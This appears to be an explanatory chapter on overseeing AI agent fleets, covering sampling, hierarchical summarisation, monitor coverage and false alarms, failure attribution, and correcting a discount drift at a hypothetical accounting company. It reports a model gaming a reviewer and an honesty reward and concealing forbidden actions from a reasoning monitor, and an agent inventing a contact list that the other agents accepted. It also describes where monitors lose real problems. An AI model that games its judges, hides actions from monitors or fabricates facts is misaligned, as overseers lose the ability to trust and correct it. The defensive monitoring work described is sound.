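|---|---|---|---|
| 3 March | Support | We no longer support your bank's format, so please convert the file first | Correct |
| 10 March | Marketing | Import statements directly from more than 200 banks | True of those banks |
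| 12 March | Support | We have logged your import problem as a fault and will write when we have fixed it | Follows the procedure for faults |
| 20 March | Renewals | The renewal price is 5% below list and includes direct bank import | Permitted discount, accurate description of the product |

A reviewer who read each message separately would approve it. Across the messages, though, the company has told the customer that it has dropped the format, is repairing it, and is charging for it. The customer may reasonably conclude that nobody there knows what is going on. The second support agent caused the worst contradiction by treating the format's removal as a fault, but its case contained only a report of a failed import.

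Random samples of single cases almost never reveal such contradictions. The chance that two particular cases from the same day are both among the 60 sampled is about one in 10,000. Even if 100 customers each got contradictory answers from two support agents that day, the sample would include both answers for at least one customer only 1% of the time.

Anthropic has seen a similar problem with misuse of its models. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes the company's plan to keep data from its most capable models for 30 days, because some attacks consist of requests that look harmless one at a time. Anthropic says it caught several attacks on its customers only by looking across many requests over time. The accounting company likewise needs to keep messages from all its agents under one customer number for at least as long as a renewal negotiation lasts.

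With $50 million of contracts at $20,000 each, the company has 2,500 customers, who each send about 50 support cases a month on average. Reading all of one customer's cases for a month would take two and a half hours, so a person could cover six customers in the 15 hours a week it takes to read 60 cases a day. Those six customers' cases would also give a less precise estimate of the fleet's overall breach rate than 300 separate cases, because one customer's cases tend to resemble each other. A person can read all the cases from a few customers to learn what goes wrong, but covering all 2,500 requires software.

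### How hierarchical summarisation works

Hierarchical summarisation uses a model to summarise each interaction, then summarises those summaries to show patterns across many interactions. Anthropic used this method to look for misuse of a feature, launched in October 2024, that lets Claude operate a computer. *Monitoring computer use via hierarchical summarization* (Sumers, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2025) describes the method.

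Their example is a user who asks Claude to click a button on a website. The user may be testing the site or running a click farm, which produces fake clicks to defraud advertisers. The usual safeguard is a classifier, a program that scores each interaction for signs of harm. But the evidence of fraud is in the number of clicks and what they have in common, so a single click tells a classifier little. If the classifier reduces each click to one number, nobody can later see the pattern.

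The method has four steps:

1. A model summarises each interaction, including any images, in a few hundred tokens (words or parts of words). A fixed structure records what the user wanted, what happened in the real world, and details such as the language.
2. A model reads hundreds of these summaries together, usually all from one user. It reports the different types of use and any potential harm, and cites interactions that support its conclusions.
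3. The same report assigns a level of harm, based on written definitions and examples. The level determines which reports a person should look at.
4. A person reads the report. If it suggests a violation, the person checks the cited interactions and a random sample of the user's others.

A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, so summarizing each interaction first makes it possible for a model to read across all of them. Three hundred interactions of 20,000 tokens each total 6 million tokens. Summaries of 300 tokens each total 90,000, which fits in the context window of many models.

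The random sample in the fourth step is a check on the citations. If a model's account of a user's activity is wrong, the model may cite the few interactions that fit, and a reviewer who read only those would agree with the account.

Sumers and colleagues use hierarchical summarisation to examine one user in depth. They use it alongside classifiers and Clio, a separate system that gives a broad view by grouping similar interactions from many users. Anthropic applies the same access rules to the summaries as to the original conversations. The accounting company should do the same, because a summary of a customer's complaints can be as confidential as the complaints.

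### From harm to strategy

To adapt the method, the accounting company replaces the definitions of harm with its strategy statement. A general request to say whether a case "supports the strategy" would produce 6,000 opinions a day that nobody could add up. Specific questions give answers that a program can count:

| Question about each interaction | What the combined answers can show |
|---|---|
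| What did the customer want, in its own words? | Problems that many customers share |
| What did the agent offer or promise, and what is it worth? | Free months and other concessions outside the discount total |
| What reason did the agent give for the offer? | A permitted reason that has become routine |
| Did the customer confirm that the problem was solved? | Closed cases with unsolved problems |
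| Did the customer mention leaving, and why? | Reasons that a short case note would lose |
| What happened that the other questions don't cover? | Problems that nobody expected |

Each answer should include the sentence it relies on, so that software can confirm that the sentence appears in the original. The model should also be able to answer "unknown", because if it has to choose between "solved" and "not solved", it will guess when the customer stops replying.

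The company then groups the answers in more than one way. Grouping by customer reveals contradictions like those over the bank format. Grouping by reason would have shown how many of the 15% discounts had only a complaint as their reason. Grouping by the customer who asked for a feature would have shown some of the 45 single-customer features before the coding agents built them. To detect drift, the company can group by week and compare the reasons agents give in June with those they gave in March.

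Programs should count wherever they can. If a model reads 50 summaries and writes that "most" discounts followed complaints, the manager can't tell whether that means 26 or 49. The model should explain what the cases in a group have in common.

Summarising a week's 30,000 support cases by customer gives up to 2,500 reports of about 12 cases each, still too many for the manager to read. A third layer could reduce these to a short weekly list giving each pattern's count, its trend, the part of the strategy it affects and the numbers of the cited cases. If the list has ten patterns and the manager reads two cited and two random cases for each, checking it takes two of the eight hours set aside for the combined work.

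A pattern can belong on the list even if it involves no breach. For example, if 300 customers in a week say they have started keeping part of their accounts in a spreadsheet, the goal of keeping mid-sized customers may be at risk even though the agents have done nothing wrong.

### How accurate machine reading is

Sumers and colleagues tested the first layer by having members of Anthropic's safeguards team compare summaries with the original interactions. They rated 96% of the summaries accurate enough to judge harm and 98% complete enough. The summaries came from a 2024 model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and current models may do better.

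Those percentages measure the quality of summaries, not the share of problems the system finds. They also apply to judgements about harm. A summary can contain everything needed to rule out fraud and still omit a customer's reason for leaving. If 2% of the accounting company's summaries lacked something important, that would be 120 a day, and they would do the most damage if they all lacked the same thing.

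The second layer is harder to assess, and Sumers and colleagues give no percentages for it. They describe the reports as highly reliable in practice. But reviewers read the original interactions only if a report suggested a violation, so this procedure would not have uncovered a harmful pattern that the report missed. The accounting company should also check a few customers whose reports contain no problems.

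Anthropic's search of 481 million transcripts provides a small test of detection. A simple filter first picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, such as public web addresses, and Claude then reviewed those. Anthropic says the search found all four known incidents again and no others as severe. Finding four out of four is encouraging, but at 95% confidence the true detection rate could be as low as 47%. Breaking into a real company's system is also easier to notice than a gradual change in how agents justify discounts.

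Even an accurate model produces many false alarms when breaches are rare. Suppose a model judges whether each case breaches the strategy, and it catches 95% of breaches but wrongly flags 5% of sound cases. If 30 of 6,000 cases are breaches, it flags about 28 breaches and 299 sound cases. Only 9% of its flags are correct, and checking all 327 would take more than 16 hours a day.

The same judge can't reliably estimate how common breaches are. It flags 5.45% of all cases. Subtracting the false alarms and correcting for missed breaches gives

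true rate = (5.45% − 5%) / (95% − 5%) = 0.5%

But if the false-alarm rate is really 4.5%, the true breach rate is 1.05%, more than twice as high. Measuring the false-alarm rate on 400 sound cases leaves a standard error of about 1.1 points, much too large to distinguish the two false-alarm rates. When breaches are rare, the company can use the judge to find candidates, but it should estimate the breach rate from the random sample that people read.

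### How much Anthropic reads of its own agents' work

Anthropic's monitoring of its own staff's use of agents combines these techniques on a large scale. Two Claude models review records after the event. One reads only a model's output, including its written reasoning, while the other also reads the request. Using the figures from the Risk Report, ai.rud.is lists how much of each type of internal traffic they covered:

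| Internal traffic | What the monitor reads | Share covered |
|---|---|---|
| Output with written reasoning from the most common agent software | Output | All |
| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output | 5% |
| Steps in common coding agents where a tool could have a significant effect | Request and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Request and output | 0.2% |
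| All other traffic | Request and output | 0.02%, inconsistently |

A second stage removes common false alarms and uses hierarchical summarisation to pick out the most worrying actions. About 50 trajectories, each the record of one agent's run, reach people each week. Because people see so few, what they find depends almost entirely on how well the earlier stages select them.

According to ai.rud.is, the security incidents that led Anthropic to raise one of its risk ratings all occurred in traffic of which it monitored only 0.2%. If an incident involves ten requests and each is sampled independently at that rate, the chance that the sample includes any of them is about 2%. The Risk Report covers the period to mid-July. At the end of August, Anthropic announced in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that monitoring now covered most other internal use of its frontier agents.

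According to thezvi, the second stage reduces false alarms about 185-fold but also discards many real problems, in two cases most of them. At the accounting company, a similar filter might receive 1,850 false alarms and 20 real breaches in a week and pass on ten false alarms and eight breaches. A person could read those 18 cases in under an hour, compared with more than 93 hours for all 1,870, but would never see the other 12 breaches.

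Whether that loss is acceptable depends on which breaches the filter discards. Thezvi points out that losses that follow a pattern are much more worrying than random ones. A fault that recurs 20 times a week will soon reach the manager if the filter discards breaches at random, but the manager will never hear about free months of service if the filter always discards them as ordinary goodwill. The company can look for such a pattern by reading some of the discarded cases. With 12 breaches among 1,852 discarded cases, a random sample of 60 has a 32% chance of including at least one. Reading 60 a week for four weeks raises that chance to 79%.

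Reading only what the monitors flag also fails if the monitors stop working. From May 2025 to April 2026, one setting at Anthropic disabled the software that blocks dangerous biological requests in conversations with outside contractors. ai.rud.is reports that the same setting turned off the record of flagged requests, so nothing reached a reviewer. The gap affected about 50,000 people and 133 million exchanges. Anthropic could check for misuse afterward only because it had kept the conversations. It had Claude Sonnet 5 search them, and the model flagged 62. Leaving aside deliberate tests, Anthropic found no worrying misuse in those 62.

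An empty queue could therefore mean that nothing is wrong or that the software has failed. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* recommends regularly sending a known violation through the filters. The accounting company could add an invented customer with the four contradictory bank messages to each week's batch. If the customer doesn't appear on the manager's list, someone should find out which stage lost it.

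### Judges with the same blind spots

A model judge may overlook an error for the same reason an agent made it. If the agents don't count a free month as a discount, a judge running on the same model may not either. Using a different model helps only partly, because different models also share errors. An unclear strategy statement can also lead an agent and a judge to the same wrong answer, as it might have for the customer whose headcount had grown.

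Overall agreement with a human reader is a poor test of a judge. If 95 of 100 cases are sound, a judge that approves everything agrees with a perfect reader 95% of the time and finds no breaches. The company should build a separate test set with plenty of breaches, including the kinds of mistakes the agents typically make, and measure how many the judge catches. People should decide the right answers before seeing the judge's verdicts.

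Agents can also learn to write for the judge. In February 2026, Anthropic saw signs of this while training Claude Mythos Preview, which had begun addressing code comments to "the reviewer" even in tasks that mentioned no reviewer. It also added excessive disclaimers to score well on a reward for honesty. Anthropic rolled training back three days and changed the tasks. An accounting agent that adds "this complies with our discount policy" to every quote might influence a judge in the same way. The company can test this by removing such sentences from 50 quotes and checking whether the judge's verdicts change.

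Reading an agent's reasoning can help, as it did with the shared notebook, but training can make the reasoning less informative. If training rewards a model for what it writes while reasoning, the model may learn to write what earns the reward. Anthropic tries to avoid rewarding the reasoning, but found that it had done so by mistake in 5.1% of training episodes for Mythos Preview and in smaller shares for other recent models. *Anthropic's AI Risk Report* says that Mythos Preview was also better at concealing forbidden actions in tests where a monitor could read its reasoning. thezvi adds that Anthropic saw no sign that the reasoning had become less faithful in general.

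For the accounting company, the safest approach is to judge the agents' actions and use their reasoning only to understand those actions. A judge should compare the quote with the customer's record and the strategy statement before reading the agent's explanation. If the agent claims that a customer threatened to leave, a program can check whether the conversation contains such a threat.

Human readers also wrongly reject correct flags. Anthropic found that its reviewers had dismissed flags on some flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. It is now tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag. In a queue where only 9% of flags are correct, a reader gets used to dismissing them, so the accounting company should require a reason for each dismissal and have a second person recheck a few of the dismissed flags.

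### What summaries leave out

A summary built from fixed questions omits anything the questions don't cover. In the spreadsheet example, the agents solved the customers' problems, offered nothing improper and recorded no customer threatening to leave. Without the last question on the company's list, all 300 cases would look like successes.

Open instructions can catch some of these omissions. Sumers and colleagues told their model to report anything plainly harmful, even if the written definitions didn't mention it. It flagged attempts to buy ingredients and components for explosives, which the definitions didn't explicitly cover. One example doesn't show how many unexpected harms the model missed. A model can also recognise an obvious danger more easily than it can notice that a harmless remark about spreadsheets matters to a particular company.

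thezvi argues that monitors should also flag behaviour they can't explain, and that no type of activity should be entirely exempt from review. Anthropic's monitors skip steps in which an agent uses no tool, on the theory that such steps can't do harm directly. By thezvi's reading, this leaves out places where a model might plan something or try to persuade a user. The accounting company would make a similar mistake if it reviewed only cases that led to a discount, refund or ticket. A support agent can lose a customer with words alone.

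Open questions produce many irrelevant answers, so the company should group the answers before anyone reads them. If the model mentions the spreadsheets in only 30% of the 300 cases, that still gives 90 similar remarks in a week, enough to form a visible group. If only three customers had mentioned the spreadsheets, the group would probably be lost among other small ones, and a person reading full cases would be unlikely to find those three either.

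The company can improve the questions by comparing full cases with their summaries. Each week a person reads ten random cases and writes down what matters in each before opening the summaries. If the person notes in two of the ten that a customer had to explain the same problem twice, and neither summary mentions it, the company adds a question about repeated explanations. If it has kept the original cases, it can then run the new question over older ones to find out whether the problem is new.

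If the company keeps adding questions, the list will become too long for models to follow well. The company can drop a question that has yielded nothing useful for several months, unless it is tied directly to the strategy statement. For example, a question about promised features may yield nothing for half a year because the agents are following the rule, but the company would need it again after the next change of model or instructions.

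## Finding the cause of a shortfall and correcting it

When discounts on the accounting company's renewals average 12% for two weeks, the alarm goes off. The manager then knows that the fleet is departing from the strategy but not why. Telling the agents to offer smaller discounts suits only some of the possible causes. If the figure itself is wrong, smaller discounts will drive customers away for no reason.

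### The order of diagnosis

The manager can check five possible causes in the order the table lists them. Each check depends on the ones above it, because the manager can't tell whether an agent departed from the strategy until the figure is right and the strategy is clear.

| Possible cause | Evidence that points to it | Check on the 12% average |
|---|---|---|
| The measure is wrong | The figure changes when someone recalculates it from the original records | Divide the discounts on the invoices by the list price of the same contracts |
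| The strategy is wrong or misstated | People who follow the statement get the same result as the agents | Have a colleague price 24 of the contracts from the statement alone |
| The division of work is wrong | The result improves when one agent does the whole job | Have one agent prepare 40 of the renewals in full |
| One agent is at fault | Most of the shortfall comes from that agent's work | Compare the forty agents' averages |
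| The interaction between agents is at fault | The shortfall disappears when agents can't see each other's work | Redraft the same quotes without the shared notes |

A wrong measure is the quickest cause to rule out. Suppose that in one week 40 contracts of $10,000 get 13% off and ten contracts of $60,000 get 8% off. The average of the percentages is 12%, but the discounts come to $100,000 on $1 million of contracts, which is 10%. A program that averages the percentages would raise a false alarm. In this case, though, the invoices show $240,000 of discounts on $2 million, so discounts really are 12% of the contracts' value.

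Next, a colleague prices 24 of the contracts using only the strategy statement. If the colleague also averaged 12%, the problem would be in the statement. If customers kept refusing offers near 10%, the target might be out of reach, and the company's leaders would have to decide whether to change it. The colleague averages 10.1%, while the agents averaged 12.2% on the same contracts. If the differences between the two prices for each contract have a standard deviation of 4 points, the average difference has a standard error of 0.8, so the 2.1-point gap is probably real.

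To test whether dividing the work caused the shortfall, one agent with the same instructions and notes prepares 40 of the renewals from start to finish. Its discounts also average about 12%, so splitting the job isn't the cause. It makes sense to check the division of work before blaming an agent. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) draws on the failures that Cemri and colleagues classified and concludes that poor coordination and faulty design do as much harm as individual models' mistakes.

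A single faulty agent cannot move the average discount by two points. Each of the forty agents handles about one-fortieth of the quotes, and none can offer a discount of more than 15%. If 39 agents averaged 10% and one always gave 15%, the overall average would be 10.125%. A two-point error must come from something that many agents share or pass to each other.

### Why a result is hard to trace

Reid and colleagues describe three obstacles to finding out which agent or step caused a result. One is that the record is fragmented. The complaint is in a support agent's context, the price is in a renewals agent's, and the reason for the price may be in a note that another agent wrote. The company needs a log of the whole chain, including messages between agents and intermediate results. It also needs a separate ID for every running agent, because nobody can compare the forty averages if the log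 lists only "renewals agent".

Even with a complete record, the decisive step can be hard to identify. Suppose one agent misreads a customer's headcount, another calculates a price from it, and a checking agent approves the quote. Any of the three agents could have prevented the error.

Finally, there may be no decisive step, because the harm came from many actions that were each reasonable. Reid and colleagues call this diffuse causation, and it may explain the 12%. Some weeks before the alarm, the company told its renewals agents to start from offers that similar customers had accepted. The agents record accepted offers in shared notes. If they offer 8% and 12% equally often, and 60% of customers accept the smaller discount and 90% the larger, the accepted offers average

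(0.6 × 8% + 0.9 × 12%) / (0.6 + 0.9) = 10.4%

although all the offers average 10%. The next round of quotes then starts from 10.4%. If each round adds another 0.4 points, the average reaches 12% after five rounds. Every note is accurate, and every agent follows its instructions.

Reid and colleagues hold that such a result can be attributed only to the participating agents as a group. But whoever wrote the instruction can change it. Reid and colleagues recommend assigning responsibility to named roles or owners in advance, so that correcting a fault doesn't depend on finding one agent to blame.

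In *Moral Hazard in Teams* (1982), the economist Bengt Holmström analysed the human version of this problem, in which only the joint result is visible. If forty partners split their earnings equally, and an hour of extra effort costs one partner $10 but earns the group $100, that partner receives only $2.50 and has no financial reason to make the effort. Holmström proved that no way of dividing the entire result among the partners gives all of them the right incentive. An outsider can provide that incentive by withholding everyone's pay when the result falls short, without knowing who shirked.

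Withholding pay doesn't affect AI agents, but another of Holmström's conclusions helps with diagnosis. Comparing team members is useful only for what it reveals about conditions that affect them all. If a competitor's price cut raises all forty agents' discounts, comparing the agents removes that effect and reveals any agent that is doing worse than the rest. But the comparison also hides any fault they share. If all forty agents average a 12% discount, none stands out, so the manager has to compare them with something outside the group, such as the colleague's prices.

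### How well software finds the decisive step

Research on automatically tracing failures to their cause mostly concerns single tasks. *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) defines the decisive error as the earliest mistake whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Its benchmark, Who&When, contains 184 failures from 127 multi-agent systems. Three experts spent 84 hours labelling them, or about 27 minutes per failure, and were unsure of 15% to 30% of their labels. The best automated methods at the time named the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%.

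Newer methods reconstruct how an error spread. *Adaptive Influence Graphs for Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (Bakish, Dudai and colleagues, 2026) uses a model to turn the log into a graph of what each action took from earlier ones. An agent then works backwards through the graph, checking it against the log. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Liao, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) selects up to four suspect steps and uses a model to judge whether correcting each one would have prevented the failure. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead trains a small statistical model on labelled failures. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, a benchmark whose records include what each agent received as well as what it wrote.

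| Method | Failures | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, automatically assembled teams | 71.2% | 55.2% |
| Bakish and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 63.8% | 29.3% |
| Liao and colleagues | Who&When, hand-built team | 74.1% | 32.8% |
| Chen and colleagues, given the task's correct answer | TraceElephant | 65.9% | 30.3% |
| Duan and colleagues | TraceElephant | – | 27.1% |
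| Duan and colleagues | Deliberately planted errors | – | 90.9% |

The two step scores for the hand-built team differ by only two logs out of 58, which is too few to show which method is better. Nguyen-Thanh, Fang and colleagues (2026) report a step score of 34.5% in *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?*, but on only half of those logs. In *CatchBench* (2026), even the newest models, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5, named the decisive step in only 45% to 50% of failed runs.

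Scores on planted errors are a poor guide to performance on real failures. Duan and colleagues' method scored 90.9% on planted errors but only 27.1% on real failures, partly because the real failures averaged 27 steps instead of six and provided far fewer labelled examples for training. A manager will usually have long records and few labelled examples too, so the lower figure is more realistic.

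One reason for the low scores is that later steps often look worse than the mistake that caused them, which Nguyen-Thanh and colleagues call downstream contamination. If an agent enters a plausible but wrong customer number, the next ten steps may be error messages and retries, and software that looks for the worst step will pick a retry. Incomplete records are another reason. Chen and colleagues' best method for fixed records found 30% of decisive steps when given the full record but only 17% when given just the agents' outputs. Rerunning the system from the suspected step raised the average from 30.3% to 33.3%. These results suggest that good records solve only part of the problem, although Reid and colleagues treat an unclear decisive step as a matter of better record-keeping.

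There may also be more than one right answer about which step caused a failure. In *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems*, Kim and colleagues (2026) found that experts differed on the step in up to about 60% of cases. They argue that models score badly largely because benchmarks accept only one answer. The rules for assigning blame also differ. For the misread headcount, the agent that misread it is at fault under Zhang and colleagues' rule, while a checking agent whose job was to catch the error is at fault under Chen and colleagues' rule. The possibility of several right answers probably explains some of the low scores but not all, since Chen and colleagues' experts agreed fairly well on the step before any discussion, scoring 0.64 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

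A manager can therefore use the software to decide where to start reading. In 84% of the failures from automatically assembled teams, Bakish and colleagues' method came within three steps of the decisive step, so a person could read about seven steps instead of the whole log. In and colleagues recommend running a model several times to collect different plausible causes. But all these methods start from a failed task, and none of the company's quotes failed, so the methods can help explain one wrong price but not an average of 12%.

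### How a shared file kept an error alive

Shared notes can spread a mistake that can't be explained from any single agent's record. AI Village's *The Story of the World’s First AI-Organized Event* describes a case from 2025 in a project that gives agents their own computers, a group chat open to human visitors and a common goal. Four agents were trying to gather 100 people to celebrate a story the agents had written. They ran on OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.7 and Claude Opus 4.

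The o3 agent invented a mailing list of 93 people and told the Sonnet agent to look it up. Sonnet treated this as an instruction to create the file, and made an empty one named as an export of the list. All four agents then searched for the contacts for four days, although several people repeatedly told them the list had never existed. Opus tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the project's help desk. Sonnet made a similar list that included three venues, and o3 later added some media outlets. The agents each worked two hours a day, so the search took up to 32 hours of agent time before they accepted that there was no list. The event still went ahead in a San Francisco park, with 23 people.

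The empty file made an invented claim look true, because an agent checking for the list would find a file with the right name. AI Village reports that o3 made things up more than the other agents, which tended to accept its claims and save them to memory. Corrections in the chat apparently didn't remove the saved claims. According to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You’re Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*, an agent can often catch a mistake within a session by checking its log of actions, but after enough summaries only the conclusion is left, and the next agent takes it as given.

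Using models from three companies didn't protect the group, because all four agents worked from the same claim. This is a single anecdote about older models, and the organisers don't know why the agents took up some information and ignored the rest. The other agents all ignored a picture that Gemini emailed them, for example. But Anthropic's safety-research agents also passed on a decision through a shared notebook, so the risk isn't limited to one project.

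At the accounting company, a note that "mid-sized customers expect 12%" could last just as long. Every shared note should therefore list the agent that wrote it, the cases it relies on and an expiry date. Software can reject a note that cites a nonexistent case, and an agent can open the cited cases instead of trusting the conclusion.

### Testing the suspected cause

The manager now suspects that the instruction to start from accepted offers caused the shortfall. But a competitor cut its prices in the same month, so the manager needs a randomised comparison to tell the two possible causes apart.

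A program assigns the next 400 renewal accounts at random, 200 to the old instructions and 200 to the new ones. With a standard deviation of 4 points per quote, the standard error of the difference is

√(4²/200 + 4²/200) = 0.4 points

If discounts average 12% under the new instructions and 10% under the old, the 2-point difference is five standard errors, with a 95% interval of about 1.2 to 2.8 points. The new instructions almost certainly raise discounts.

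At 50 quotes a week, the test takes eight weeks, and the 200 quotes under the new instructions cost the company an extra $80,000. Using 100 accounts in each group would halve the time and the cost. The standard error would rise to 0.57 points, but a two-point difference would still be clear. The company has to choose the number of accounts before the test starts, because stopping as soon as the difference looks convincing makes it more likely to mistake a chance result for a real one.

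The standard error of 0.4 points is also right only if quotes are independent within each group. An error that affects both groups equally, such as a misleading report about the market, cancels out of the difference, but an error shared within only one group does not. If quotes within each group had a correlation of 0.12, the standard error would be 2 points, and the same result could easily be chance. The company can check for this by splitting each group into several pools with separate notes and measuring how much the pools' averages vary. The two groups need separate notes in any case, because accepted offers from agents on the old instructions would otherwise lead agents on the new ones to give smaller discounts, which would hide part of the effect.

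The manager should start with draft quotes, which can answer part of the question in an afternoon. The agents prepare 200 quotes under the new instructions without sending them, once with the shared notes and once without. If the average discount is 12% with the notes and 10.1% without them, the new instructions raise discounts through the notes. Only the live test can show what discounts agents and customers finally agree on, because drafts don't show how customers respond.

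### Choosing a correction

| Correction | When it fits | Cost at the accounting company |
|---|---|---|
| Change the instructions | Agents follow them and the result is still wrong | Three hours to check 60 backbrief answers at three minutes each, and the risk of a new fault |
| Clear the shared notes | Agents keep acting on something false or outdated | Loss of useful notes, such as how a customer wants its invoices |
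| Divide the work differently | A limit or a job gets lost between agents | New handoffs to design and test |
| Pause part of the fleet | Harm is growing faster than the manager can find the cause | For renewals, a delay to $1 million of quotes each week |
| Undo actions | The actions are recent and reversible | Staff time, and goodwill if customers already know |

To correct the 12% average, the company should restore the old instructions and delete the notes about accepted offers, keeping a copy as evidence. If it deleted the notes but kept the new instruction, the agents would write similar notes and the discounts would start to climb again. If it changed only the instruction, an agent might still find the notes and use them.

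Pausing renewals is harder to justify. The extra two percentage points of discount cost the company $20,000 a week, the price of one average contract. If a week's pause makes even one average customer leave, the company loses $20,000 this year and again in later years. A budget for total discounts would hold the average discount at 10% while the manager looks for the cause. But if support agents were sending customers other customers' financial records, the manager should pause those agents at once, because a disclosure can't be undone.

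A pause has to reach agents that are already in the middle of a task. Reid and colleagues recommend checking an agent's permission at every privileged action, not only when the task begins. They also suggest giving agents a maximum running time, so that any agent that a shutdown misses will stop by itself.

How much the company can undo depends on how far an action has gone. It can delete a draft quote, but a quote sent to a customer is a promise, and a signed contract is binding. Reid and colleagues want reviewers to be able to roll back staged actions, which agents have prepared but not yet carried out. If the company holds each quote for one working day before sending it, about ten quotes worth $200,000 at list price are reversible at any time. The two weeks of quotes that set off the alarm contain $40,000 of excess discounts, most of which the company will have to honour. It can still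 mark them as mistakes in the customers' records so that next year's agents don't start from them.

### Checking that the correction worked

The software should record the version of the instructions with every quote, so that a program can find any agent still using the wrong version. But checking the whole fleet from quotes alone takes too long. If 50 quotes in a week are spread at random among 40 agents, each agent has a (39/40)⁵⁰, or 28%, chance of sending none, so about 11 agents can't be checked from that week's quotes.

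The company can instead give each agent a test case that has a different answer under each version. For example, if the customer in the test resembles one that accepted 14%, an agent that still starts from accepted offers will quote close to 14%. Asking the agents which instructions they follow is a weaker check, because Kruthof found that models could restate their constraints accurately and still break them. The manager should also search the shared notes again after a week, because an agent with an old conversation open may have written the deleted information back.

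The next two weeks' 100 quotes then show whether the discounts have fallen. Assuming the quotes are independent, their average discount should be between about 9.2% and 10.8% if the correction worked, and near 12% if it changed nothing.

A new fault may take longer to appear. Agents that can no longer offer a 12% discount might give away free months instead, which the company's guard measure would show within weeks. They might also lose more mid-sized customers, which is harder to detect. With 100 renewal decisions, the retention rate has a standard error of 2.7 points, so a fall from 92% to 89% could go unnoticed for months. In the meantime, the manager can read what customers say when they refuse an offer. The company should also rerun the test cases from earlier corrections, since fixing one fault can bring back another.

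For a larger change, such as a new division of work, Reid and colleagues recommend testing the whole system in a controlled environment, starting with a few agents and gradually adding more. Testers should also introduce faults, such as contradictory information or a missing agent, to see whether the system stops them from spreading. Even a realistic test can end too soon, because failures caused by interaction often build up slowly. The notes raised discounts by 0.4 points a round, less than the 0.57-point standard error of a week's average, so a one-week trial would probably have missed the problem. The company should repeat its checks after six and twelve weeks, when a slow rise would be large enough to see.
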